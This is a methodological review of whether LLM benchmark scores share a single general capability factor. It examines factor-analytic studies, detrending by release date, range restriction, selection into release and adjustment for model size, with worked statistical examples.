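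These three factors are compatible with a strong general factor. Burnell and colleagues rotated their solution, a standard step that redistributes the shared variation to make each factor easier to interpret. The factors still correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51. The mean correlation of 0.56 among the 27 tasks also means that the first principal component captures at least 58% of the variance. One could therefore describe the same data as one large dimension or as three related abilities.

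The study also found that larger models scored higher on all three factors. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). If instruction training caused both differences, it raised one skill and lowered the other, which a single underlying ability alone can't explain. But the study covered only 29 models, which also differed in other ways, so the correlations can't establish the cause.

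Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. They began with 3,862 models, many of them slight variations on others. Counting fifty near-copies as fifty observations would make the results look far more certain than they are. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates with a clustering method, then dropped models with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This left 591 models, some of which could still have come from the same base model under different names.

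The mean correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance but did not describe the data well on its own, so the final model added a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, but that model did not produce a usable solution.

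The choice and length of the tests weaken the comparison with humans. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow choice may have inflated the general factor. The tests also contained many questions, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was 0.63.

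Years of general progress probably contributed less to the correlations in their sample than in Epoch AI's. They drew the 591 models from a set of 2,415, and the middle half of that set's submission dates fell within 99 days. The models still differed widely in size and in the base models their creators had started from.

Results for more recent models are similar. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance and correlated with every benchmark at more than 0.76.

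By contrast, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors among 60 models and 44 tasks, though they don't claim that eight is the one correct number. They kept any factor that captured more variance than a single average test, and aimed to capture 85% of the total variance. A target that high requires several factors unless the first is extremely dominant. Their tasks were also more varied, including summarisation, dialogue and ethical judgement.

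In narrower fields, a single dimension can account for most of the variance. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, the first component captured 95% of the variance. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark, one factor captured 82%.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors or components kept | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% together |
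| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% by the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Target of 85% together |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 1 | 82% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 1 | 95% |

The highest share, for cybersecurity, comes from the smallest sample, with only ten models and 23 tests. Random scores in a sample that size would typically give a first component of about 25%. The cybersecurity result is far above that, but ten models that differ greatly in overall strength can easily produce a nearly perfect ranking. Krakauer's first component of 90% also comes from a small sample of 19 models and five benchmarks.

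The creativity factor in *AGC-Bench* might simply be general capability, which the paper's appendix treats as a threat to the finding. A strong factor within one field doesn't show that the field has a separate ability, because a general factor would produce the same pattern.

### Differences that averages hide

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate strongly even when the individual questions barely correlate. Suppose every pair of questions, whether from the same test or different tests, correlates at 0.05. Two tests of 200 questions each would then correlate at 0.91. The total scores would appear to measure nearly the same thing, even though a model's result on one question would barely help predict its result on another.

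This may help explain an apparently contradictory result. *JE-IRT* (2025) represents each model and each question as a point in a space with many dimensions. The differences between models were spread fairly evenly over those dimensions, so the paper concludes that abilities are not low-dimensional. But the effective number of dimensions rose as the researchers made the space larger, so the result partly depends on their choice of method.

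*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also used individual questions, comparing six possible structures on more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The best structure had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. When predicting answers the researchers had held back, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. Separate benchmark factors with no general factor also reached 95%, but described the correlations between questions less well. The general factor therefore helps explain why benchmarks move together, but it misses consistent differences between them.

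As in Ilić and Gignac's sample, many leaderboard entries were modified versions of a small number of base models. Thousands of entries therefore contain much less independent information than the same number of unrelated models would.

Tests of AI agents allow a further separation, because an agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that passes information to the model and carries out the model's actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Its statistical model splits each result into several parts, including differences between models that hold across benchmarks and scaffolds, and advantages that a model has only on one benchmark or only with one scaffold.

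They then estimated how reliably a ranking reflects the lasting differences, measuring reliability as the squared correlation between models' measured scores and their lasting components. Reliability was about 0.44 for a typical single benchmark (a correlation of 0.66) and rose to 0.75 (a correlation of 0.87) when the same number of tasks was spread over nine benchmarks. Adding tasks to one benchmark helped much less. Even an unlimited number would have raised its reliability by at most about 0.10, because more tasks of the same kind can't average out an advantage tied to a particular scaffold.

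The estimated lasting differences between models, meaning those that persist across benchmarks and scaffolds, also predicted how models ranked on four agent benchmarks that the researchers had left out. Rank agreement, measured from −1 to 1, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the original scores. Each comparison used between 6 and 20 models. Hardy and colleagues describe this as evidence of predictive value, "not proof of a universal one-dimensional agent capability". More training compute could produce lasting differences just as well as a single ability could.

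### Prediction within the sampled population

These studies provide good evidence that scores on some tests predict scores on others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) is one of the clearest demonstrations. The researchers tested 65 models on 163 tasks with no missing scores, so they didn't have to fill in gaps or compare tests taken by different models. In each trial, they fitted a statistical model to 55 of the AI models and used it to predict the performance of the other ten.

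From a new model's answers to 16 questions, the method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below seven percentage points. It used a general ability dimension and several others, and it outperformed a version with only one dimension. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of the main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the results also apply to them.

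Each trial used ten models chosen at random from the same collection as the other 55. This is a fair test of whether the relationships hold for similar models, but not of what happens when a developer changes how it trains a model, which is when the single-ability and shared-input explanations make different predictions.

Some skills fit the general pattern poorly. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten AI models. Average performance on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average performance on 11 standard benchmarks. But one version of Raven's matrices, which asks the test-taker to complete a pattern of shapes, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09 when the models saw the puzzles as images. Ten models are too few to measure either correlation precisely, but the difference shows how a high correlation between averages can hide a skill that doesn't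 follow the others.

The pattern also changes when the test-takers include people. Most people do very well on the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI and score near chance on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, while many AI models do the reverse, so no single scale can represent both groups accurately. A four-axis version of the ECI from 2026 therefore scores each AI model and each group of people separately on fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-back scores much better than a one-axis version does.

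The four axes depend heavily on assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores exist. Without them, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. To get a consistent set, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, with larger gains after longer gaps. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. The assumption about releases builds improvement over time into every axis, so a correlation between the axes can't show whether one ability or several separate investments caused that improvement.

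The comparison with people shows that whether tests yield a single ranking depends on which test-takers are in the sample and how they acquired their skills, as well as on the tests themselves.

A language model's size is one measurable candidate for a shared cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factors found in studies such as Burnell and colleagues' and Ilić and Gignac's are largely proxies for parameter count. If so, these factors could predict performance very well among models whose skills grow with size, but fail to predict a skill that a developer had deliberately trained or removed.

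## Removing the time trend and comparing models of one generation

Release date is the easiest proxy for shared inputs to remove from a set of scores, because every model has one. Detrending subtracts the score predicted from a model's release date from its actual score. Within-generation comparison uses only models released close together. If skills correlated only because later models are better at everything, either method should make the correlations disappear. In Krakauer's data, the correlations weaken but remain strong.

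### The same problem in research on ageing

Psychologists who study ageing met this problem earlier. Suppose researchers test the hearing and memory of people aged 40 to 90. Both get worse with age on average, so the two scores correlate, even if people whose hearing declines quickly are no more likely than others to lose their memory quickly. Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman (2006), in *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data*, showed this with algebra and by simulating individual lives. They warned that average differences between age groups could alone produce the overlap that earlier studies had found among age-related abilities. They proposed comparing people of nearly the same age instead, one narrow age group at a time.

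Some psychologists think mixed-age samples are more useful than this suggests. In *Correct identification and explanation of age-related changes are always possible*, Molenaar replied to related work by Hofer and Sliwinski with simulations in which an analysis of mixed-age data found the true sources of variation. Such an analysis must describe the effect of age correctly. The effect of release date on AI models is hard to describe correctly because their scores follow S-shaped curves and can jump when a new training method arrives.

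### Detrending the scores

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. Most scores came from the developers' own technical reports, and only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on all of five tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond.

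For each test, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date. The slopes ranged from 9 percentage points a year (MMLU) to 34 (MATH), and release date explained 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. He then correlated the residuals.

All ten correlations between residuals were positive. The first principal component captured 77% of the variance, down from 90% before detrending. In a parallel analysis with 10,000 shuffled datasets, the first component was almost never that large. In a second analysis, with 22 models and without GPQA Diamond, the first component's share fell similarly, from 93% to 81%.

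The mean correlation between residuals was 0.71. Krakauer compares this with a mean of 0.82 before detrending, but that figure covers eight benchmarks, including several that are not among these five. The first component gives a fairer comparison. When *K* tests have nearly equal weights, as they do here, the variance of the first component is about 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the mean correlation and each test has a variance of 1. For the five tests before detrending, that variance is 4.50, so

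$$1 + 4r = 4.50, \qquad r \approx 0.87$$

Detrending therefore lowered the mean correlation by about 0.16, rather than the 0.11 that the paper's comparison suggests.

Even the larger figure understates the role of release date. If date explains 60% of the variance in every score, which is near the middle of the range, it accounts for 0.60 of the 0.87 correlation, or about two-thirds. The partial correlation is still 0.27 / 0.40 = 0.68, close to the 0.71 in the data, because detrending also removes 60% of each score's variance.

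The remaining correlation doesn't require a single ability, because models released at about the same time can differ greatly in their other inputs. On a scale where the weakest of the 19 models scores 0 and the strongest scores 100, GPT-4 scores 58 and Llama 2 70B Chat, released four months later, scores 0. OpenAI used far more compute to train GPT-4 than Meta used for Llama 2, so GPT-4 would tend to be above the trend on many tests and Llama 2 below it. If one shared input were the only connection between the skills, it would need to correlate with release date at 0.83 to produce the correlations of 0.87 before detrending and 0.68 after it. Training compute could plausibly be that input.

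Fitting the time trend with straight lines may also add to the correlation between residuals. Krakauer found that S-shaped curves fit the record scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond better than straight lines. When a trend curves, a straight line overestimates or underestimates the scores of models from the middle of the period on several tests together, so their residuals correlate. This effect is probably small. Even if scores rose steeply at first and levelled off completely by the end, a straight line would miss only about 6% of the trend's variance. With date explaining 60% of the variance in each score, that error could produce a correlation of only about 0.1 between otherwise unrelated residuals.

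### Results within each generation

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods according to how developers were making progress. Two of these periods have enough models to analyse on all five tests. From March 2023 to March 2024, developers mainly trained larger models on more data. From April to September 2024, more companies were competing, and designs became more varied.

| Sample | Models | Share of the first component | Mean correlation this implies |
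|---|---|---|---|
| All periods, original scores | 19 | 90% | 0.87 |
| All periods, detrended | 19 | 77% | 0.71 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% | 0.89 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% | 0.72 |

Without GPQA Diamond, the first component captured 92% of the variance in the earlier period (eight models) and 80% in the later one (seven models). Its share fell to 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but only four models from that period had the necessary scores, too few for a statistical test.

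Krakauer regards the strong correlations within each period as the best evidence against the view that the general factor is only a statistical regularity. They count against the simplest shared-input explanation, in which skills correlate only because later models are better, but not against versions in which the shared input varies among models of the same age, as model size and training compute do.

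### Whether generality fell

The paper's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to the difference between the two periods. Krakauer argues that skills became less closely connected as companies began to specialise. He thinks the passage of time cannot explain the fall from 92% to 77%, because there is almost no trend within a six-month period. He also notes that the detrended figure for all 19 models matches the 77% for the later period.

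The earlier period, however, lasted thirteen months. At the average rate of improvement, MATH scores would rise by about 37 percentage points in thirteen months and 17 in six, so the 92% includes more of the time trend than the later figure does. Detrending the earlier period separately might bring it down to about 77% as well, in which case generality would not have fallen. The match with the detrended figure is at least as consistent with this reading as with Krakauer's, because the 19 models include those from the earlier period.

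The fall could also be explained by a narrower range of general capability among the later models. A mean correlation of 0.89 implies that the variance all five tests share is about eight times the variance specific to each test (0.89 / 0.11). At 0.72, it is only 2.6 times as large. If the specific variance stayed the same, the correlation would fall this much if the later models were about 55% as spread out in general capability as the earlier ones. The earlier period covers a wide range, including both GPT-4 and the weakest of the 19 models.

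Ceiling effects probably narrowed the spread further. The average score rose from 59% in the earlier period to 80% in the later one. When most models score above 90% on a test such as GSM8K, they may differ by only a point or two, and prompt wording or a few errors in the answer key could produce gaps that small. Such gaps would correlate poorly with anything, even if one ability drove every skill.

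Seven models per period are also too few to measure the change well. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the agreement between two benchmarks depends on which models are included. In the smallest groups, the standard deviation of the rank correlation was close to 0.25. For one pair of chatbot rankings, the correlation ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models. The paper recommends using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range. An average over ten pairs of tests varies less than a single correlation, but the pairs all use the same seven models, so a fall from 0.89 to 0.72 could easily be due to chance.

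The shuffling tests check only whether each period has a general factor at all. When scores for seven models were shuffled, the first component captured at least about 58% of the variance in one of every twenty shuffles. Both 92% and 77% are well above that, but the tests don't show that the two figures differ from each other.

Krakauer reports one test for a change over time. He added models one by one in order of release, recalculated the first component's share of the variance in four benchmarks at each step, and compared the sequence with random reorderings. The share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Only 0.4% of the reorderings showed as large a departure from a steady level. However, each figure is based on almost the same models as the one before, so neighbouring figures are similar whether or not anything has changed. Yule's running totals produced strong correlations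 by chance for much the same reason. Krakauer acknowledges this overlap and also that the test cannot separate a gradual trend from a structural change.

Krakauer's other evidence is a change in the factor's direction, that is, in how much weight each test receives. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-test analysis turned the direction by 6.4 degrees, while most other models turned it by one to three. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns it by 5.6 degrees, so the result depends heavily on one model. The change also makes little practical difference, because two indices whose weights differ by 6.4 degrees would correlate above 0.99 in these data and rank the models almost identically. Krakauer suggests that newer models leave procedural work to tools such as code interpreters, but he notes that these benchmarks are meant to test models without tools.

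*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found no sign that different kinds of capability have separated. It split 53 models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later. In both groups, a reasoning test correlated with a knowledge test about as strongly as with another reasoning test. More generally, the mean correlation between capability tests of the same kind was within 0.01 of the mean between tests of different kinds. If developers had begun to specialise by type of skill, the difference should have grown among the newer models.

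This result doesn't exclude a fall in generality, because both averages could have dropped by the same amount. Each group also covers more than a year of releases and a wide range of sizes. The open models in the full sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and differences that large could easily hide a modest amount of specialisation.

### Residuals from the index itself

Krakauer also looked for narrower groups of skills by subtracting the general factor from the scores and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten residual correlations were negative, and the mean was −0.24. He interprets this as evidence that models improve at one skill at the expense of another, but the calculation would produce a negative average even without such trade-offs.

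The problem is clearest with two tests. A model that scores 80 on one and 60 on the other has an average of 70, so its residuals are +10 and −10. A model that scores 50 and 54 has residuals of −2 and +2. Each model's two residuals always sum to zero, so across models they correlate at exactly −1, however closely related the two skills are.

With more tests, the same constraint applies to all the residuals together. If *K* equally weighted tests make up the index, each model's residuals add up to zero. The variance of that sum across models must therefore be zero too. Let *v* be the average variance of a residual and *c* the average covariance between two of them. Then

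$$Kv + K(K-1)c = 0, \qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

When the residuals have equal variances, their mean correlation is *c* / *v*, which is −0.25 for five tests. The weights in Krakauer's index are nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.46, so the mean correlation of −0.24 is almost exactly the value that follows from the arithmetic.

The detrended scores are a direct check for trade-offs, because release date is not calculated from the scores and so doesn't force the residuals to cancel. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80 after subtracting the general factor, the most negative result Krakauer reports for the full sample, but at +0.47 after subtracting the time trend instead. Models that are unusually good at school arithmetic for their release date therefore tend to be unusually good at graduate science questions too, though more so at one than the other.

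Educational researchers know about this negative bias because they use residual correlations to check whether exam questions share anything besides the ability being tested. In *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) simulated exams in which a single ability explained all the connections between questions. The largest residual correlation that arose by chance depended on the number of questions and test-takers, so no fixed cut-off suited every exam. They recommend comparing each residual correlation with the average of all of them rather than with zero, and using simulations matched to the data to decide what is unusually large. They also report an earlier warning that such correlations are hard to interpret with fewer than 20 questions, and Krakauer's index has only five tests.

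Some of Krakauer's patterns disappear when the baseline is −0.25 instead of zero, and others remain. He describes MMLU as isolated because its residuals correlate with those of the other tests at −0.40, −0.35, −0.15 and +0.01. These average −0.22, so MMLU is about as connected to the other tests as the arithmetic allows. The correlations between MATH and GPQA Diamond (+0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (+0.53) are far above the baseline. He calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution.

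Differences in difficulty could produce the same two pairs. MATH and GPQA Diamond were the harder tests for most of this period, and when scores follow S-shaped curves, they rise on easy tests before hard ones. Suppose a weak, a middling and a strong model score 50%, 90% and 95% on each of two easy tests, and 30%, 35% and 75% on each of two hard ones. Relative to its average, the middling model does well on both easy tests and badly on both hard ones. The easy tests then form one group and the hard tests another, even if a single ability determines every score.

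The groups were also unstable over time. When Krakauer subtracted each period's own general factor, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 in the earlier period to +0.13 in the later one. He attributes the drop to companies starting to specialise. With seven models in each period, the drop is about two standard errors if one treats these as ordinary correlations. Among ten independent pairs of tests, at least one would change that much by chance about a third of the time. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond hardly changed (−0.74 and −0.77). A lasting difference in difficulty would explain this as well as a lasting difference in skill would.

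The same constraint affects Epoch AI's "Claudiness" dimension. When the first principal component gives every test a positive weight, each later component must have both positive and negative weights. A model that scores high on Claudiness is therefore good at agentic tasks and bad at vision only relative to its general level, and it could still be better than its predecessor at both.

Leaving the two tests under study out of the index removes the forced negative correlation, but zero is still the wrong baseline. The average of the remaining three tests measures the general factor imperfectly, so both residuals still contain some of it. If one factor explains all the correlations between the five tests, and each pair correlates at 0.87, the two residuals will correlate at about +0.24. Both biases shrink as the number of tests grows. The forced correlation is only −0.026 with 40 equally weighted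 tests, but would be −0.33 with four, the fewest the ECI accepts for a model.

### Range restriction

Comparing models of one generation lowers correlations even when the relationship between skills stays the same. Suppose a skill correlates with the index at 0.8 across all releases, with both measured in standard deviations. The skill then rises by 0.8 for each unit of the index, and scatter with a standard deviation of 0.6 accounts for the rest of its variance (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). If models from one generation have only 40% of the full spread on the index, the correlation among them is

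$$r = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{(0.8 \times 0.4)^2 + 0.6^2}} = \frac{0.32}{0.68} = 0.47$$

A one-unit increase in the index still predicts a 0.8-unit increase in the skill. The correlation falls because the index varies less while the scatter is as large as before. A spread 40% as large as the full one is realistic for a single generation. The best ECI score has risen by about 50 points since GPT-4. Models spaced evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and 40% of that is about 6.

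Measurement noise lowers the correlation further, especially in a narrow sample. If the index and the skill score each contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.77 across all releases and from 0.47 to 0.40 within the generation.

Perlitz and colleagues found this effect in real benchmark data. They compared groups of models with neighbouring ranks, such as third to seventh, with random groups of the same size. Rankings from different benchmarks were less similar for the neighbouring models, especially in small groups. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks.

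Range restriction may also explain the surprisingly low correlation (0.04) in Krakauer's data between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Krakauer suggests instead that programming and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But MMLU-Pro is recent, so most models with scores on both tests are recent too, and many of them already did very well on HumanEval. The older MMLU, which covers a wider range of models, correlates strongly with HumanEval.

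Researchers should therefore compare slopes as well as correlations. If a skill has stopped following the index, its slope within a generation should be close to zero. If only the range has narrowed, the slope should be about the same as across all releases. Krakauer's method hides this difference because it rescales the scores to have the same spread in each period before calculating the components.

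Noise in the index makes slopes too shallow. In the example above, it would reduce the slope within the generation from 0.8 to 0.64. Slopes on percentage scores also flatten near a test's ceiling, so it helps to convert the scores to a scale that stretches the extremes, as Epoch AI did for its component analysis. Small samples also make slopes imprecise. With seven models, the standard error in this example would be about 0.6 even without measurement noise, so a true slope of 0.8 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 57 models from one generation.

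Psychologists often correct for a narrow range by calculating what the correlation would have been in the full sample. If *u* is the full spread divided by the restricted spread, the usual formula is

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.47 and *u* = 2.5, this recovers 0.80. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* explains that such corrections assume a linear relationship and constant scatter, although they usually improve the estimate even when these assumptions fail. Benchmark scores violate both assumptions near a ceiling. The correction also assumes that the relationship within a generation holds across generations, so it can't show that the two relationships are the same.

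### Selection into release

Researchers usually see only the models that developers release, and the decision to release a model can depend on the skills under study. University admissions create a similar problem. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* describes how researchers treat the correlation between entrance tests and later results among admitted students as if it applied to all applicants, which the psychologist Cyril Burt called a "time-honoured fallacy". Admitted students have a narrower range of test scores than all applicants, so a useful entrance test can appear almost worthless.

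Selection on overall quality can weaken correlations further. Suppose a developer trains many candidate models whose mathematics and programming scores correlate at 0.5, and releases the half with the highest combined scores. Among the released models, the correlation falls to about 0.04. A candidate that is weak at mathematics gets released only if it is good enough at programming to make up for it, which creates a negative relationship that nearly cancels the positive one. If the skills were uncorrelated before selection, they would correlate at about −0.47 afterward, which outsiders could mistake for a trade-off built into the models.

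Selection can also strengthen correlations across generations. If a developer holds back any new model that scores lower than its predecessor on an important benchmark, the released models will improve on all the important benchmarks together. Outsiders would never see the candidates that gained in mathematics but got worse at programming.

A related problem is that developers choose which scores to publish. Krakauer's analysis requires a score on all five tests, which excludes 20 of the 39 models. Many early models came out before GPQA Diamond existed, and developers often stopped reporting the older tests for later models. If developers also leave out tests on which their models do badly, the models left in the analysis will look more evenly capable than models in general.

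### Correlating gains between releases

Another way to remove the trend is to compare successive models in the same family and correlate their gains on different tests. Suppose three releases score 40%, 60% and 70% on a mathematics test and 30%, 55% and 60% on a programming test. The gains are 20 and 10 points in mathematics, and 25 and 5 in programming. Across many pairs of successive releases, a positive correlation would mean that releases with above-average gains in one skill tend to have above-average gains in the other.

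*Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* (Tucker-Drob, Briley and colleagues, 2014) is a close counterpart from research on ageing. It followed people born in 1936 and examined how changes in their different mental abilities between the ages of 70 and 73 were related. Everyone was the same age, so average differences between age groups could not produce the correlations. According to the paper, most earlier studies of such changes used people of mixed ages and intervals of six years or more. The parallel with AI is imperfect because the study tested the same people twice, whereas a developer may train a new release from scratch.

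Taking differences removes some trends that subtracting a straight line does not. Yule's running totals wander up and down, so subtracting a line still leaves long rises and falls that can match by chance. Subtracting each total from the next recovers his original random draws, which rarely produced strong correlations. His smoothest series would need to be differenced twice.

Before correlating the gains, a researcher should adjust them for the time between releases, because a model released a year after its predecessor will usually gain more on every test than one released after three months. The researcher should also compare models of the same tier. The step from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3 Opus, for example, is a difference in size within one generation rather than progress over time.

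Noise is a more serious difficulty, because a gain includes the errors of two scores. Suppose the true gains on two tests correlate at 0.8 and have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The errors in a gain then have a variance of 2 × 2.5² = 12.5, and the observed correlation is 0.8 × 25 / (25 + 12.5) = 0.53. The method also needs many releases with scores on the same tests. Krakauer's data include 11 models from Anthropic and 10 from OpenAI, but so many scores are missing that only some of the gains between releases could be used.

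Gains between releases can still share a cause, because a release that uses ten times as much compute as its predecessor will probably gain more on most tests than one that uses twice as much.

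## Adjusting for model size and training compute

Researchers who know a model's size or training compute can adjust for it directly instead of using release date as a proxy. They use the same method as detrending, but predict each score from the logarithm of the model's size, so that every tenfold increase in size counts as an equal step.

### Parameters, data and compute

Parameter count, training data and compute are different inputs, although researchers often use one in place of another. They measure training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, calculate training compute *C* from the number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D*:

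$$C = 6ND$$

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² operations, the same as training a model with 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Adjusting only for compute ignores the tenfold difference in size between these models. If the adjustment is only for parameters, it ignores differences in compute between models of the same size. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has used 7.5 times as much compute as one trained on 2 trillion.

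The choice matters because model size helps some skills more than others. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that the logarithm of size explained 81% of the variance in how well models recalled facts from training, but only about 50% for linguistic competence. Recall also improved about twice as fast as linguistic competence as size increased.

Few studies separate the effect of parameter count from that of training data. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did so for 41 open models on a task that requires tracking a character's false beliefs. Parameter count, training tokens and instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) together explained 44% of the variance in accuracy. Only parameter count had a statistically clear effect, about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. With 41 models, this is weak evidence that data doesn't matter,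 and a token count doesn't measure the quality of the text.

Developers of closed models, which people can use but not download, rarely publish parameter or token counts, since these could help competitors. Outsiders rely on estimates, such as Epoch AI's compute figure for Grok 4. The two main studies of size and the general factor, by Kearns and by Hardy and colleagues in *AI Cartography*, both use open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so they leave out most of the strongest models, which matter most for forecasts based on the ECI.

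### Nineteen reasoning tasks

Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including detecting sarcasm, working out who is lying, and tracking objects as people swap them. Models on the leaderboard range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters.

For each task, he predicted the score from the number of parameters *n* with an S-shaped curve:

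$$\text{score} = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\ln n - \beta)}}$$

This resembles the ECI formula, with the logarithm of size in place of capability. The added term *c* is the score from guessing, such as 50% on a task with two options. The share of variance explained by size ranged from 12% on a task about who is lying to 52% on a task about humorous changes to names.

The adjustment lowered the mean rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and afterwards a few pairs of tasks had slightly negative correlations. The largest eigenvalue, which is the variance of the first principal component when every task has a variance of 1, fell from 11.70 to 9.34. The total variance of the 19 tasks is 19, so the first component's share fell from about 62% to 49%.

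The correlation fell by only a quarter, but size accounts for about half of it. If size explains a share *q* of the variance in every task, the partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.64 - q}{1 - q} = 0.48, \qquad q \approx 0.31$$

Size then accounts for 0.31 of the original correlation of 0.64. Adjusting for size lowers the correlation by less than 0.31 because it also reduces each task's variance, as happened when Krakauer adjusted for release date.

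Other estimates of the role of scale are similar. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores among 809 models. Hardy and colleagues attribute 26% of the variance in leaderboard scores to size, after setting aside differences in benchmark difficulty. The samples probably overlap, so the three estimates are not independent.

A single shared input could still explain all of the correlation that remained in Kearns's data after adjusting for parameter count. To produce a correlation of 0.64 before the adjustment and 0.48 after it, that input would need to correlate with log parameter count at about 0.7. Training compute could plausibly do so, because log parameter count would correlate with log compute at 1/√2, or about 0.71, if the logarithms of parameters and tokens varied equally and independently across models. The result therefore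 rules out parameter count, but not compute, as the only link between the tasks.

### One factor or two

Kearns makes the stronger claim that including model size in a factor model shows the general factor to be illusory. A standard factor model of the 19 tasks gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance and a second with 16%. His proposed model, which lets size influence every factor, gave two large factors with 41% and 36%.

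However, the proposed model differs from the standard one in two ways. Besides adding size, Kearns transformed the scores to allow for their S-shaped relationship with ability. He fitted all four combinations, which makes it possible to see which change mattered:

| Scores | Size included | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% |
| Original | Yes | Not reported |
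| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

With transformed scores, the factor splits almost the same way whether or not the model includes size, so the transformation is enough to split it. The shares for original scores with size are missing, so it is unclear whether including size could also split the factor without the transformation.

The transformation greatly expands differences near the guessing level. Leaving aside a constant and a scaling factor for each task, it replaces a score *s* with

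$$\ln\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - s}\right)$$

On a task with two options, the transformation turns a rise from 51% to 55% into a gain of 1.7 units, but a rise from 75% to 79% into a gain of only 0.3. Most of the tasks have 250 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and much of the difference that the transformation magnifies there may be noise.

The new factors could also reflect task difficulty. Kearns reports that the largest factor (tasks such as counting and parsing simple formulas) starts to improve in fairly small models. The next (tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement) improves at larger sizes, and the 14% factor (tasks such as tracking shuffled objects) appears mostly in the largest models. These may be three capabilities, as Kearns thinks, or one capability tested at three levels of difficulty. The transformation should remove the effect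 of difficulty if the S-shaped curve is exactly right, but it can't recover differences between models that all score at chance.

Finding two factors does not rule out a general one. In the proposed model, size explains 38% of the variance in one of the two large factors and 55% in the other. Size alone would therefore make them correlate at about √(0.38 × 0.55) = 0.46, and a general factor could summarise that correlation.

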